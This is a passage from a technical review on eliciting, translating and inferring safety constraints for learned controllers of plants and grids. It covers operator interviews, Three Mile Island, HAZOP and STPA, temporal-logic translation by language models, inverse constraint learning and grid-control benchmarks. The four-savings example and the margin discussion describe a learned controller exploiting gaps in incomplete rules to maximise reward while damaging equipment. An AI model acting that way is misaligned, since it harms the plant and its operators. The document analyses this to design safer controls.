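When nobody has equations for the plant, a program can learn them. *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator* (Colen, Schram and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a simulation of the electron accelerator at Jefferson Lab in Virginia. The controller set the field strength in each accelerating cavity to limit heat and shutdowns while keeping the beam's energy gain inside a narrow band. A second model learned to predict the energy gain from the settings, and the controller used this prediction to stay in the band. At first the prediction was poor and the controller's reward fell. In the smaller test problems,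 one or two of the eight training runs for each goal still ended outside the band. A learned model makes a constraint usable, but it can't support a proof unless someone knows how large its errors are.

One version of the model was a formula that an operator or engineer could check line by line, which they couldn't do with a neural network. The formula kept only the simple linear terms from a library of mathematical terms, and these matched the known physics.

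### Does it take less knowledge to say what to avoid?

The main argument for eliciting constraints is that ruling out some actions takes less knowledge than writing a complete policy, which must specify a good action in every state. In the larger grid tasks that Marchesini and colleagues describe, a single substation can have over 65,000 configurations. A dispatcher can forbid reconnecting a line under maintenance without knowing which configuration is best.

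Constraints are also easier to combine than XCON's rules were. Each one removes actions from the permitted set, so they can be applied in any order, and adding one cannot restore an action that another has removed. An operator who can't explain how to run the plant well may also still recognise a bad action when they see one.

All of this concerns how hard the constraints are to write. The argument that an incomplete list of them protects the plant is much weaker. A gap in the written rules does harm only if someone takes an action the rules failed to forbid, and human operators avoid such actions out of habit. A learned controller has no such habits and does whatever earns the highest reward. People often forbid an action because it is tempting, as with starting the largest pump first, which is the fastest way to refill the tanks.

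Suppose a controller has four ways to save electricity.

| Way of saving | Saving | Effect on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | Damages a motor |
| B | 7% | Strips rust from the pipe |
| C | 6% | Wears out a valve |
| D | 4% | None |

With no constraints, the controller chooses A. If the operators mention the motor, it chooses B, and if they also mention the rust, it chooses C. The engineer has then recovered two of the three limits, but the controller is still damaging the plant all day. It chooses D only once it has the last limit too. A method that recovers 70% of what operators know may therefore remove far less than 70% of the harm.

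Margins disappear in the same way. In the smallest of the accelerator problems, Colen and colleagues found that a standard controller with a penalty for leaving the energy band quickly settled at the band's lower edge. This was correct, since lower fields produce less heat. But operators who give a limit of 80 degrees may have run the equipment above 75 for only an hour a year. They know only that 80 is safe for an hour, but a learned controller might stay there for months.

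Real controllers don't find every gap, although the example of the four savings assumes one that does. A controller that trains in a simulator can exploit only what the simulator contains. But if the simulator doesn't model rust, nothing in it will discourage method B. The designers can also account for some of the harm in the reward, for instance by subtracting a penalty for every pump start.

It is safer for the filter to permit only what operators have done in similar states than to permit everything they have not forbidden. This protects the pipe even if nobody mentions rust, because no operator ever started the largest pump after a quiet night. The plant gives up any improvement that lies outside past practice, but engineers can recover some of that by widening the permitted set one tested step at a time. The knowledge argument therefore holds only in a limited form, in which a few stated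 prohibitions are useful for correcting a cautious default but dangerous as the only barrier.

### Three Mile Island

Adding constraints until nothing dangerous remains is itself risky, because a sound rule can do harm outside the circumstances it was meant for. The best-known case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, published its findings that year in *The Need for Change*.

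The reactor's cooling water was under high pressure. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of water with a cushion of steam above it, kept that pressure steady. If water filled the tank, the cushion would be gone, and the operators would find it harder to control the pressure and might damage the system. They had been trained not to let this happen.

That morning the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then failed to close, so the reactor began to lose water. About two minutes later the emergency pumps started automatically and delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. But steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the pressuriser, so the water level there was rising. The operators took this as a sign that the system had too much water. They shut off one emergency pump and cut the other back to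 less than 100 gallons a minute.

The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and much of the reactor core melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

As a constraint, their rule would be a simple bound that keeps the pressuriser below full. A safety filter enforcing that bound without exception could have cut the cooling for the same reason, and sooner. The rule needed an exception, such as "unless the reactor may be losing water", but nobody had a reason to state it during normal running.

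The operators also lacked a reliable way to recognise that context. A light on the control panel went out when the relief valve received the signal to close, and they took this to mean that the valve had closed. No instrument directly showed the water level in the reactor. Writing the exception into a constraint would have helped only if the program had received some other evidence of a leak.

### The same command in two states

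Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give a short proof that missing context limits the accuracy of any program. Suppose a command is safe in one state of a machine and unsafe in another, and a program sees only the command. The program receives the same input in both states. If it gives the same answer in both, one answer is wrong. If it allows the command at random with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe state and 1 − q in the unsafe one. Its expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2, whatever q is.

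They tested language models on 15 such pairs from three industrial systems. In one pair, the command was to switch on a tank's heater, which the rules allowed at 40°C and forbade at 92°C. In another, the command was to run a mixer at 350 revolutions per minute, which the rules allowed when the tank was half full but not when it was almost empty. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both states.

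| Model | Pairs correct from the command alone | With the rules added | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three successes without machine state came from random variation in the answers to identical questions. One Mistral model allowed every command and the other refused every command. The model that refused was right on 66% of the 50 test cases and the other on 34%, only because more of the cases were unsafe. An engineer who tests a filter mostly on dangerous commands could mistake a program that blocks everything for one that can tell safe commands from unsafe ones.

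These models are small, and stronger ones would presumably do better once they had the state. But ordinary code that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, as it had to, because Taukoor and colleagues used the same rules to define the right answers. Still, once someone has written a rule precisely, there is little reason to have a language model reinterpret it at every decision.

### Limits that no operator has met

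Operators can describe the contexts they have seen or heard about. To find other contexts, process engineers use hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a plant could cause harm.

The most common method in chemical plants is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which grew out of work at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s. A team that usually includes operators, designers and maintenance staff goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time. For each section, they combine a quantity, such as flow or pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to describe possible deviations. They then ask what could cause each deviation, what would follow, and what protection exists.

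At the water works, considering "more flow" in the old iron pipe should lead someone to mention rust. Considering "reverse flow" might reveal that water from a customer's premises could run back into the main if the pressure dropped. Possibly no operator has seen this happen, so it would not come up in an interview about past incidents. However, a HAZOP team mostly considers one deviation at a time, so it could easily miss the combination of the pump and the half-closed valve, each of which is harmless without the other.

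System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from decisions instead of pipes. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and she and John Thomas set out the procedure in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the plant, and go through every control action. They ask about four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the decision at Three Mile Island, with the benefit of hindsight, the answers might be:

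| Way an action can be unsafe | "Cut back the emergency cooling" |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The pumps overfill the system after the leak has stopped |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | The reactor is still losing water |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Operators cut back before checking that the relief valve is shut |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The cooling stays low after the pressure has fallen |

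The analysts turn each answer into a constraint by requiring the opposite. The second answer becomes "do not cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor may be losing water", which includes the context missing from the operators' rule.

STPA suits a learned controller because analysts can ask the same questions about actions that no operator would take, such as switching pumps every minute. But they can only find hazards they understand, and at Three Mile Island they would have had to realise that the pressuriser could fill while the reactor was losing water. In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% of its power, and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes, so it suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors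 wrote a memo warning that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. The memo contained the missing constraint, so analysts should look for such reports from sister plants before relying on their imagination.

### When experts disagree

With several operators and a hazard analysis, an engineer will soon have statements that contradict one another. The tempting solution is to apply the strictest version of everything. In terms of permitted sets, this means allowing only the actions that every expert accepts:

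A(s) = A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s) ∩ … ∩ Aₙ(s)

This works as a temporary measure if the permitted set never becomes empty. Suppose one operator says never to restart a pump within an hour, and another says never to leave the tanks below 3.5 metres without a pump running. If the only working pump trips at 3.4 metres, no action satisfies both rules. The engineer has to ask both operators which rule they would break in this case. They may well agree at once, and their answer then sets the order of priority. The stricter rule also isn't always the safer one, as Three Mile Island showed.

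Engineers should not average operators' conflicting limits. If one shift keeps a furnace below 1,550°C and another keeps it below 1,600°C, a limit of 1,575°C reflects neither shift's experience. The engineer should first find out whether both shifts measure the temperature at the same place. If they do, it helps to find a specific situation in which they would act differently, because the difference is often a condition that one of them took for granted. For example, one shift may run an older lining, in which case the limit should depend on the lining's age.

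Some disagreements are about facts, and a test or a maintenance record can settle those. Until then, the engineer can enforce the more cautious limit and record both views with their reasons. Other disagreements are about how much risk or cost is acceptable, such as how often the town may get brown water. More interviews won't resolve these, so a manager with the authority to accept the consequences has to decide.

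### From sentences to temporal logic

Once people agree on what a rule means, someone has to write it in a language that a program can check. For rules about order and timing, engineers often use linear temporal logic. It joins simple statements that are true or false at each step with a few operators. G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". "Never run the pump with the valve half shut" becomes

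G(valve half shut → not pump running)

Plain temporal logic has no place for numbers such as 3 metres. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that turns a written manual into a filter for language-model agents, therefore uses it only for the order of steps and leaves numerical limits to a separate solver. A related language, signal temporal logic, includes both thresholds and time intervals. In it, with time in minutes, the waiting rule for the pump is

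G(pump stops → G[0,60] not pump starting)

Even specialists find such formulas difficult to write, and several groups have tested whether language models can write them. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o, working alone, translated 49 of them correctly, or 44%. It identified 98.5% of the basic statements, so most of its trouble was in combining them. In one requirement, a value had to hold "unless" either of two events occurred, which meant that it had to hold until one of them did. GPT-4o instead treated the absence of both events as a starting condition.

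Ma and colleagues then had the model break each requirement into a tree of nested parts, and applied fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. This raised accuracy to 88.4%, and every formula was grammatically valid. However, a valid formula with the wrong meaning is more troublesome than an invalid one, because no program will reject it.

Newer models do better without such help, but they have particular difficulty with prohibitions. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, with five attempts at each. GPT 5.2 was right on 83% of its attempts and GPT 5-mini, the weakest, on 63%. All six models correctly translated a long rule about retrying until one of several things happened on every attempt. They did worst on a short rule that allows manual override except during two named conditions.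 Only 17% of attempts at this rule were correct, and four of the six models never got it right.

The same mistake at the water works would look like this. The operator says, "You can start the largest pump, except when the pipe has been quiet." The model writes

G(pipe not quiet → largest pump permitted)

This sounds right, but it says nothing about what happens when the pipe *has* been quiet. A controller that starts the pump then doesn't break the formula. The constraint that the operator meant is

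G(pipe quiet → not starting largest pump)

Operators state many of their limits as exceptions to a permission, so this result matters more to them than the overall averages do. Even at 83% accuracy, a list of 40 limits would contain about seven wrong formulas.

Times and units are another source of error. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, from fields that include industrial plant. Almost three quarters of them need some calculation first, such as converting "half an hour" to 1,800 seconds or 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. Ye and colleagues trained a small model to use ordinary calculating tools for this. The model runs on a company's own computers, so a plant can keep its requirements private. They also had to distinguish a pressure that "rises above" a limit, which is an event, from one that *is* above it. If an alarm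 rule covers only the event, it won't apply when the controller starts up with the pressure already too high.

Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "Open the valve, then start the pump, and keep the drain shut for 15 minutes" doesn't specify when the 15 minutes begin. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method that lists the possible readings so that a person can choose. On five ambiguous instructions, ChatGPT did not reliably list the same readings. Its main mistake was starting a prohibition at the wrong moment. In a plant, only the operator knows which reading is right, so someone should ask the operator instead of letting a program silently pick one.

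Operators can't be expected to read the formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formula in plain language, and they suggest drawing formulas as timelines, but a model that has misread an operator's sentence may explain the wrong formula convincingly. It would be safer to test the formula on particular cases. A program can search for a situation that the formula permits and show it to the operator with a question, such as "The pipe has been quiet all night and the controller starts the largest pump. Is that all right?" The operator can answer without knowing formal logic. The cases stored with ripple-down rules would also serve as tests of this kind.

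### Editing the rules without retraining

Limits change as the plant does, and retraining a controller for every change is slow. It can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch. In a position paper from 2026, Khandelwal and colleagues propose keeping the rules in an editable graph outside the controller. The graph links equipment, conditions and actions, and contains three kinds of entry. Applicability rules describe when an action makes sense, hard constraints forbid actions, and preferences attach a cost to actions that are allowed but undesirable. The filter enforces the hard constraints, while preferences only change the reward:

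new reward = r(s, a) − λ × preference cost

When an engineer adds a hard constraint, it changes which actions the controller may take at its next decision. The graph can also record who made each change. If it had a field for the reason, it could preserve the kind of reasoning that MYCIN's rules had lost.

Khandelwal and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge a serious risk. Every term in the graph has to correspond to something the controller can observe. If "pipe quiet" depends on a disconnected flow meter, an engineer can add a correct constraint and see no effect. The controller may also perform poorly just after a large change, because it has had little practice with the actions that remain.

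Deleting a constraint needs more care than adding one, because the filter hides what the controller would otherwise do. The controller may have been proposing to start the largest pump every night for years. If the works replaces the iron pipe and an engineer removes the constraint, the pump could start that same night. Before removing it, the engineer should check the log of blocked actions and ask the operators whether the constraint was protecting anything else.

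## Inferring constraints from what operators do

An engineer can also infer constraints from a plant's logs, demonstrations, or the moments when operators take over from a controller. This could recover limits that operators follow without noticing, but it could also prohibit actions that they avoid only out of habit.

### Rules from cases and rules from actions

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky, at the University of Illinois, published an early comparison of the two approaches. Plant pathologists described how they diagnosed soybean diseases, and the researchers wrote the descriptions down as rules. A program then derived a second set of rules from a few hundred plants that pathologists had diagnosed. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give the results for 340 cases:

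| | Rules the experts stated | Rules learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among the alternatives offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

The experts' rules nearly always listed the right disease but often didn't rank it first. The experts seem to have named most of the symptoms that mattered without conveying how to weigh them. The encoding may explain part of the problem, because the researchers used the same weights for every disease, giving 80% to the main symptoms and 20% to the confirming ones.

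The learned rules had a different weakness. One of them diagnosed purple seed stain in either of two situations, and the second required only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and seeds of normal size. It didn't require the seeds to be purple. That may be enough to tell the disease from the others in the study, but the rule would also fit a new disease that affected only the seeds. A constraint learned from a log can likewise work for years and then fail in a situation the log doesn't include.

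Also in the early 1980s, Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno derived control rules from operators' actions. One of their cases was water treatment, where an operator decides how much of a chemical to add to make dirt clump together. Their rules had a fuzzy condition and a formula, for example:

IF the water is very cloudy, THEN dose = a + b × cloudiness + c × temperature

A program chose a, b and c to fit the operator's recorded doses, so nobody had to ask what "slightly more" meant.

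Around 1990 Donald Michie, Claude Sammut and others began copying skilled control behaviour, a method they called behavioural cloning. In one experiment, three people each flew a simulated light aircraft through the same flight plan 30 times. A program turned the logs into decision trees that could fly the plan, including the landing. The researchers trained on one pilot at a time because the pilots had different styles. Such copies tended to fail in conditions the logs did not cover. They also reproduced the pilot's actions without distinguishing forbidden alternatives from merely worse ones.

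### Looking for profitable actions that nobody takes

Inverse constraint learning tries to make that separation. It works in four steps:

1. Assume a reward, such as refilling the tanks quickly and cheaply, and assume that operators come close to maximising it within the limits they keep.
2. Work out what a controller would do for that reward if it had only the limits already written down.
3. Look for behaviour that would earn more than the operators earned and that they never show.
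4. Infer that something forbids it, add that constraint, and repeat until the controller behaves like the operators.

At the invented water works, starting the largest pump after a quiet night would refill the tanks fastest. The log has no case of operators doing this, so the program infers that it is prohibited, even if no operator has mentioned rust as the reason.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that operators choose high-reward runs more often than low-reward ones, and look for the set of constraints C that makes the recorded runs D most probable:

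P(D | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

Here ξ is one recorded run, R(ξ) is its total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every run that C permits. If any recorded run breaks C, the probability is zero. Constraints don't change the rewards of the recorded runs, so the only way to raise the probability is to make Z(C) smaller. The best constraint therefore rules out the most rewarding runs that operators never made.

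### A floor with nine squares

Suppose operators steer an inspection cart across a floor of three rows and three columns, from the middle of the left column to the middle of the right column. Each move takes the cart one column to the right, with a reward of −1 if it goes straight and −2 if it goes diagonally. There are three possible routes: the one through the centre square has a total reward of −2, and those through the top and bottom squares of the middle column have −4 each. The log contains five trips, all through the top square.

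| Squares forbidden | Probability of one trip through the top | Probability of all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.107 | 0.000014 |
| Bottom | 0.119 | 0.000024 |
| Centre | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Centre and bottom | 1 | 1 |
| Top | 0 | 0 |

A program that adds one constraint at a time forbids the centre first, which makes the log about 2,300 times more probable. This inference is sensible because operators passed up an easier route five times. But forbidding the bottom square as well makes the log another 32 times more probable, and the only evidence for this second constraint is that operators kept choosing one of two equally good routes.

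*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to penalize the program for each constraint it adds. If a constraint must gain at least 5 on a natural logarithmic scale, the program forbids the centre, which gains 7.7, but not the bottom, which gains 3.5. After eight trips by the same route, however, forbidding the bottom gains 5.5 and the program accepts that constraint too, because recording the same habit for longer only makes it look more like a rule.

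Another limitation, which Scobee and Sastry acknowledge, is that their method learns a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one careless operator had driven through the centre, the program could not have forbidden that square. Years of plant logs are bound to contain a few such breaches.

### Several constraints, one log

Forbidding the corner squares in the example changes nothing, because none of the three routes uses them. We can't tell from the log whether they are safe. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues make the same point about any state that an expert never visits. They also work out one set of conditions that would identify a constraint completely, in which experts supply as many different policies as there are pairs of states and actions, and every policy reaches the constraint's limit. The example,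 with nine squares and three moves, would need 27 such policies. They call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems".

In *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025) tried to infer the layout of a small simulated power network with five regions, three power stations and five transmission lines. Their program received the demand, the costs and each station's output in 100 cases. It found a network that explained every case exactly, but with four lines in a different arrangement. This network may predict the stations' output in similar conditions as well as the true one would, but an engineer who used it to plan for the loss of a line would be working from the wrong layout.

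Kim and colleagues address this problem by collecting demonstrations of several tasks that share the same limits. A person in a kitchen avoids breaking plates whether they are serving food or washing up. In the cart example, operators might sometimes have to reach the bottom right corner. If they go through the bottom square to get there, that square can't be forbidden. Plant records covering different seasons, electricity prices and equipment outages could help in the same way, because these conditions make different actions attractive.

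An engineer can also ask for demonstrations where they would be most informative. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses this idea to reduce the number of demonstrations needed, and tests it on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm.

### Habit, caution and lack of opportunity

An action may be missing from a log because the situation for it never came up. Suppose a pump starts 100 times a year, and a certain valve is half closed 2% of the time. If the two were unrelated, the pump would start with the valve half closed about twice a year. The chance of seeing no such start is 13% after one year and 0.2% after three. An engineer with three years of logs can be fairly sure that the gap isn't due to chance. Even so, operators may not be avoiding the combination on purpose. For example, staff might half close the valve only during maintenance, when the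 pump is off anyway.

Comparing records from before and after a change gives stronger evidence of a constraint. Scobee and Sastry recorded people walking across an empty space, learned a reward from their paths, and then used later paths to detect an obstacle. If a combination of pump and valve appears in a plant's old logs but not after a particular month, the engineer can ask what changed then.

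It is harder to tell whether operators are being cautious or obeying a necessary limit. Operators who keep a tank above 3.4 metres may be leaving a margin above a limit of 3 metres, but only the 3.4 would appear in the program's data. Different shifts may also have different priorities. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with differing priorities by sorting runs into groups with similar preferences and looking for constraints that all the groups share.

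Emergencies are the largest gap because, as in the sugar factory, people who control a system well leave few records of it going wrong.

### When the assumed reward is wrong

If engineers misjudge what operators are trying to achieve, the program will infer false constraints to explain actions that don't fit the assumed goal. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, show how easily this could happen. They studied 70 production plans from a Dow plant that makes eight products in rotation. The scheduling constraints were already known, so the researchers inferred how much weight planners gave to seven possible objectives.

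Holding stock was the only cost anyone could readily quantify. A model that minimised this cost predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept, and in the full model the cost's weight came out as zero. If the researchers had treated holding cost as the known reward and looked for constraints, they might well have inferred a hard minimum stock level, when the planners actually had a strong preference for having enough to sell.

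Dixit and colleagues turned their results into 11 statements about how planners decide, and an expert planner confirmed nine of them. The planner rejected the other two, including the statement that planners weigh gaps in production against stock levels, saying they hardly ever leave the plant idle on purpose. But the plans contained a few short gaps that nobody could explain, which may have skewed the model. Under Scobee and Sastry's formula, even one such gap would rule out "never idle the plant" as a constraint.

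### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many earlier methods are hard to use in a plant because they learn what is forbidden by trying things out, or from data in which some controller has already broken the limit. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a method that uses only safe demonstrations. It trains a model of how the system responds to actions, makes small changes to the expert's actions inside that model, and treats the changed actions that appear to give a higher reward as probably forbidden.

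The main baseline, a 2024 method called ICSDICE, also learns from recorded data, but some of that data must come from controllers that may break the constraint. In the robot tasks, both methods used 50,000 expert steps, and ICSDICE used another 200,000 steps from such controllers. The table gives the share of time steps in which a controller using the learned constraint broke the real one.

| Simulated task | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
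|---|---|---|
| Maze with a wide obstacle | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Maze with a round obstacle | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag maze | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| Four-legged robot, part of the track forbidden | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| Hopping robot, part of the track forbidden | 11.1% | 1.8% |

The new method had fewer violations than ICSDICE in all nine tasks. In a fourth maze, violations fell from 17.4% to 4.2%, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the controller reached its goal there. A third method, which only imitates the expert, broke the limit in 0.1% of steps in the wide maze but reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points.

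These are large improvements, but a plant that broke a limit 8% of the time would still spend almost two hours a day outside it. Some violations came from steering, since even a planner given the true map cut corners and broke the limit in up to 6% of steps. The method also needs a known reward, and the alternatives it generates are only as good as its model of what happens away from the demonstrations.

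The direction of an error matters as well as its size. In one test, the form of the constraint was known, and the programs only had to find where the forbidden part of the track began. For the four-legged robot, it began at −3. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of −2.05 would have closed off safe ground, while ICSDICE's estimate of −3.99 would have let the robot go about one unit into the forbidden area.

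Zhang and colleagues used only simulated tasks, and Ren and colleagues generated their power data from random costs and demands. Dixit and colleagues used a working plant's records but took its constraints as given. None of the three studies inferred an unwritten limit from the logs of real infrastructure.

### Learning from takeovers

Operators who supervise a learning controller can produce the data that ordinary logs lack. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, using a simulated robot that fits window panels into a wall with 2 millimetres to spare on each side. An operator first gave 50 demonstrations by remote control. The robot then practised for three hours while the operator watched and took over when, for example, the panel stopped moving, touched on one side only or began to lose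 suction.

The operator was in control for only 12 minutes of the three hours when the panel started on a rack, and 15 minutes when it started on the ground. Afterwards the robot seated the panel without help in all 100 test runs from each starting position. The same operator did all the demonstrations and takeovers, and the researchers report one training session for each method, so another operator might get different results.

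The robot learned a skill, but nobody extracted a list of limits from the takeovers. A takeover is good evidence of a limit because it rules out the possibility that operators avoided an action only because they had no opportunity to take it. If a supervised controller tries to start the largest pump and the operator cancels the command, that one event is more informative than years in which nobody tried to start it. Where a trial would be risky, the controller can instead propose actions for the operator to accept or reject.

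Engineers would have to record why each takeover happened. Jin and colleagues distinguish takeovers that prevent a jam from those made at low risk to show the robot a rare recovery. Operators use the same control for both, so a program that treated every takeover as a sign of danger would forbid some harmless states. The timing of a takeover also depends on the operator's own safety margin, so a nervous operator will step in earlier.

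An action can also be unsafe even if the operator does not take over, because some effects appear late. An operator can see a panel jam at once, but brown water may not reach the town until the next shift.

Watching a controller for hours is also tedious, and inconsistent corrections can teach it the wrong thing. In *Novel automated interactive reinforcement learning framework with a constraint-based supervisor*, Elguea-Aguinaco, Aguirre-Ortuzar and colleagues (2025) replaced the human supervisor with a program that corrects a robot according to explicit constraints, including the order and timing of steps. The robot learned to disassemble equipment alongside a person, and succeeded at least 95% of the time in simulation and 90% in reality. This saves the operator's time, but somebody has to state the constraints first.

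### Asking and watching

The two approaches tend to find different limits.

| Kind of limit | Asking operators | Watching operators |
|---|---|---|
| One that people keep without thinking | Often missed | Found, if breaking it would raise the assumed reward |
| The usual threshold in normal running | Often vague | Fairly precise, but includes the operators' margin |
| One that matters only in emergencies | Found through stories of past incidents | Rarely in the log |
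| One that nobody is tempted to break | Sometimes mentioned | Not found |
| Reasons, exceptions and priorities | Available, though sometimes wrong | Mostly guesswork |

Failing to infer a limit that operators have no incentive to break matters less if the learned controller has the same reward, because it will have no incentive to break the limit either. This no longer holds when the reward changes. For example, if the works adds a bonus for using electricity at night, the controller may find a new shortcut that no operator had reason to avoid.

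At Dow the two approaches worked well together. A planner could easily say which objectives mattered but not how much each one did. The weights came from the plans, and the planner caught two mistakes in a second interview. The planner rejected the idea that the stock at the end of a production run mattered more than the stock at the start. The results of a refined model, which let the weights change over the course of the plan, matched the planner's view.

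To check an inferred constraint, an engineer can show the operator a recorded moment when it seemed to affect the operator's choice and describe the higher-reward alternative. The engineer might say, "At 02:50 you started the smallest pump. The largest would have filled the tanks two hours sooner. Would you have used it?" "Never" suggests a constraint, "I'd rather not" suggests a penalty in the reward, and "That would have been fine" suggests a habit. The engineer can then change one detail of the situation at a time to find the exceptions.

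Operators may also agree with whatever a computer appears to have discovered. An engineer could test for this by mixing in a few made-up limits and seeing whether operators reject them. The Dow planner's two rejections are some evidence against such automatic agreement, but they come from only one person.

An operator's rejection of an inferred constraint doesn't prove that the constraint is unnecessary. If the log shows that operators have passed up a profitable action for years, the engineer should keep the constraint until a cautious trial shows that it isn't needed. The laser builders whom Collins visited would probably have said that the length of their electrical lead didn't matter, even though it did.

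## Simulation tests of controllers given operator knowledge

An engineer who has collected operators' habits and limits still has to test whether they improve a learned controller. This is easiest in simulation, where the engineer can train the same controller with and without that knowledge, and nobody is harmed if the controller causes a blackout.

### Two habits of grid operators

Marchesini and colleagues made a direct comparison of this kind in RL2Grid, a set of tasks they designed with grid operators. A controller has to keep a simulated grid running for a month, divided into about 8,000 five-minute steps. The run ends early if customers go without power or part of the grid becomes isolated. The survival rate is the share of the month completed, so a run that ends halfway through scores 0.5.

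The controller works mainly by switching. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and customers connect, and moving a connection from one busbar to the other changes the path of the power. The researchers turned two of the operators' habits into code:

- **Do nothing.** While every line is below 95% of its capacity, leave the grid alone.
- **Restore the layout.** While every line is below 95%, return the substations to their original connections, one per step, starting with the one that has changed most.

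With either habit, the learner acts only when a line goes above 95%. Operators prefer the original layout in normal conditions, but a learner has trouble returning to it by trial and error because there are so many possible switches.

The researchers tested the habits with three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC). The table gives the survival rates on four simulated grids.

| Algorithm and habit | 14 substations | 36 substations, with surprise line failures | 118 substations | 118 substations, with surprise line failures and batteries |
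|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no habit | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| DQN, do nothing | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DQN, restore the layout | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| PPO, no habit | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| PPO, do nothing | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| PPO, restore the layout | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SAC, no habit | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| SAC, do nothing | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
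| SAC, restore the layout | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The habits helped in all but one case, even though they slowed the program and so gave each learner less practice in its allotted 48 hours of computing time. They were far from enough on the larger grids, where the best result, 0.29, means that the grid collapsed after about eight days.

Doing nothing worked better on the smallest grid, but restoring the layout worked better on all the larger ones, particularly those with surprise failures. An engineer who tested both habits only on the smallest grid would therefore have picked the wrong one for the others. Some of these differences are small, however, and each figure averages only five training runs.

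It is also unclear how much the learners contributed, because the main comparison doesn't include a program that does nothing all month. DQN's rise from 0.07 to 0.86 may mostly reflect how much harm a poor controller does by switching unnecessarily.

These results appear to be current, since *PowerZooJax* (September 2026) and *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (November 2026) both still cite the 2025 version of RL2Grid. But learning can do better on a grid than it does with standard algorithms. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reviews more specialised designs and concludes that learned controllers can be effective on such tasks.

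### Two constraints that training failed to meet

Marchesini and colleagues also wrote two constraints, based on the main ways in which grids fail. The first forbids unmet demand and isolated sections of the grid. Each step adds 1 to a monthly total if demand exceeds supply and 1 if any section is isolated, and the total must be zero. The second limits overloads. Each step adds 1 for every line above its capacity and 1 for every line that the simulator has disconnected because of an overload, and the monthly total must stay below a set threshold.

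They trained a version of PPO with each constraint on the 14-substation grid, using the self-adjusting penalty that is standard for constrained Markov decision processes. This version failed to control the grid, often broke the constraints, and overloaded lines more than the controllers without constraints. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the training problem too hard.

This doesn't show that the first constraint was bad. Unmet demand or an isolated section ends the run, so any controller that lasts the month has met that constraint. PPO with the do-nothing habit came close to doing so every time on the same grid, so a good solution existed that the training method did not find. The second constraint is harder to judge. The unconstrained controllers broke it too, so the tests don't show whether any controller could meet the threshold and keep the grid running.

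The penalty itself may be part of the trouble. In its simplest form, the program updates the weight λ after each round of training by

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

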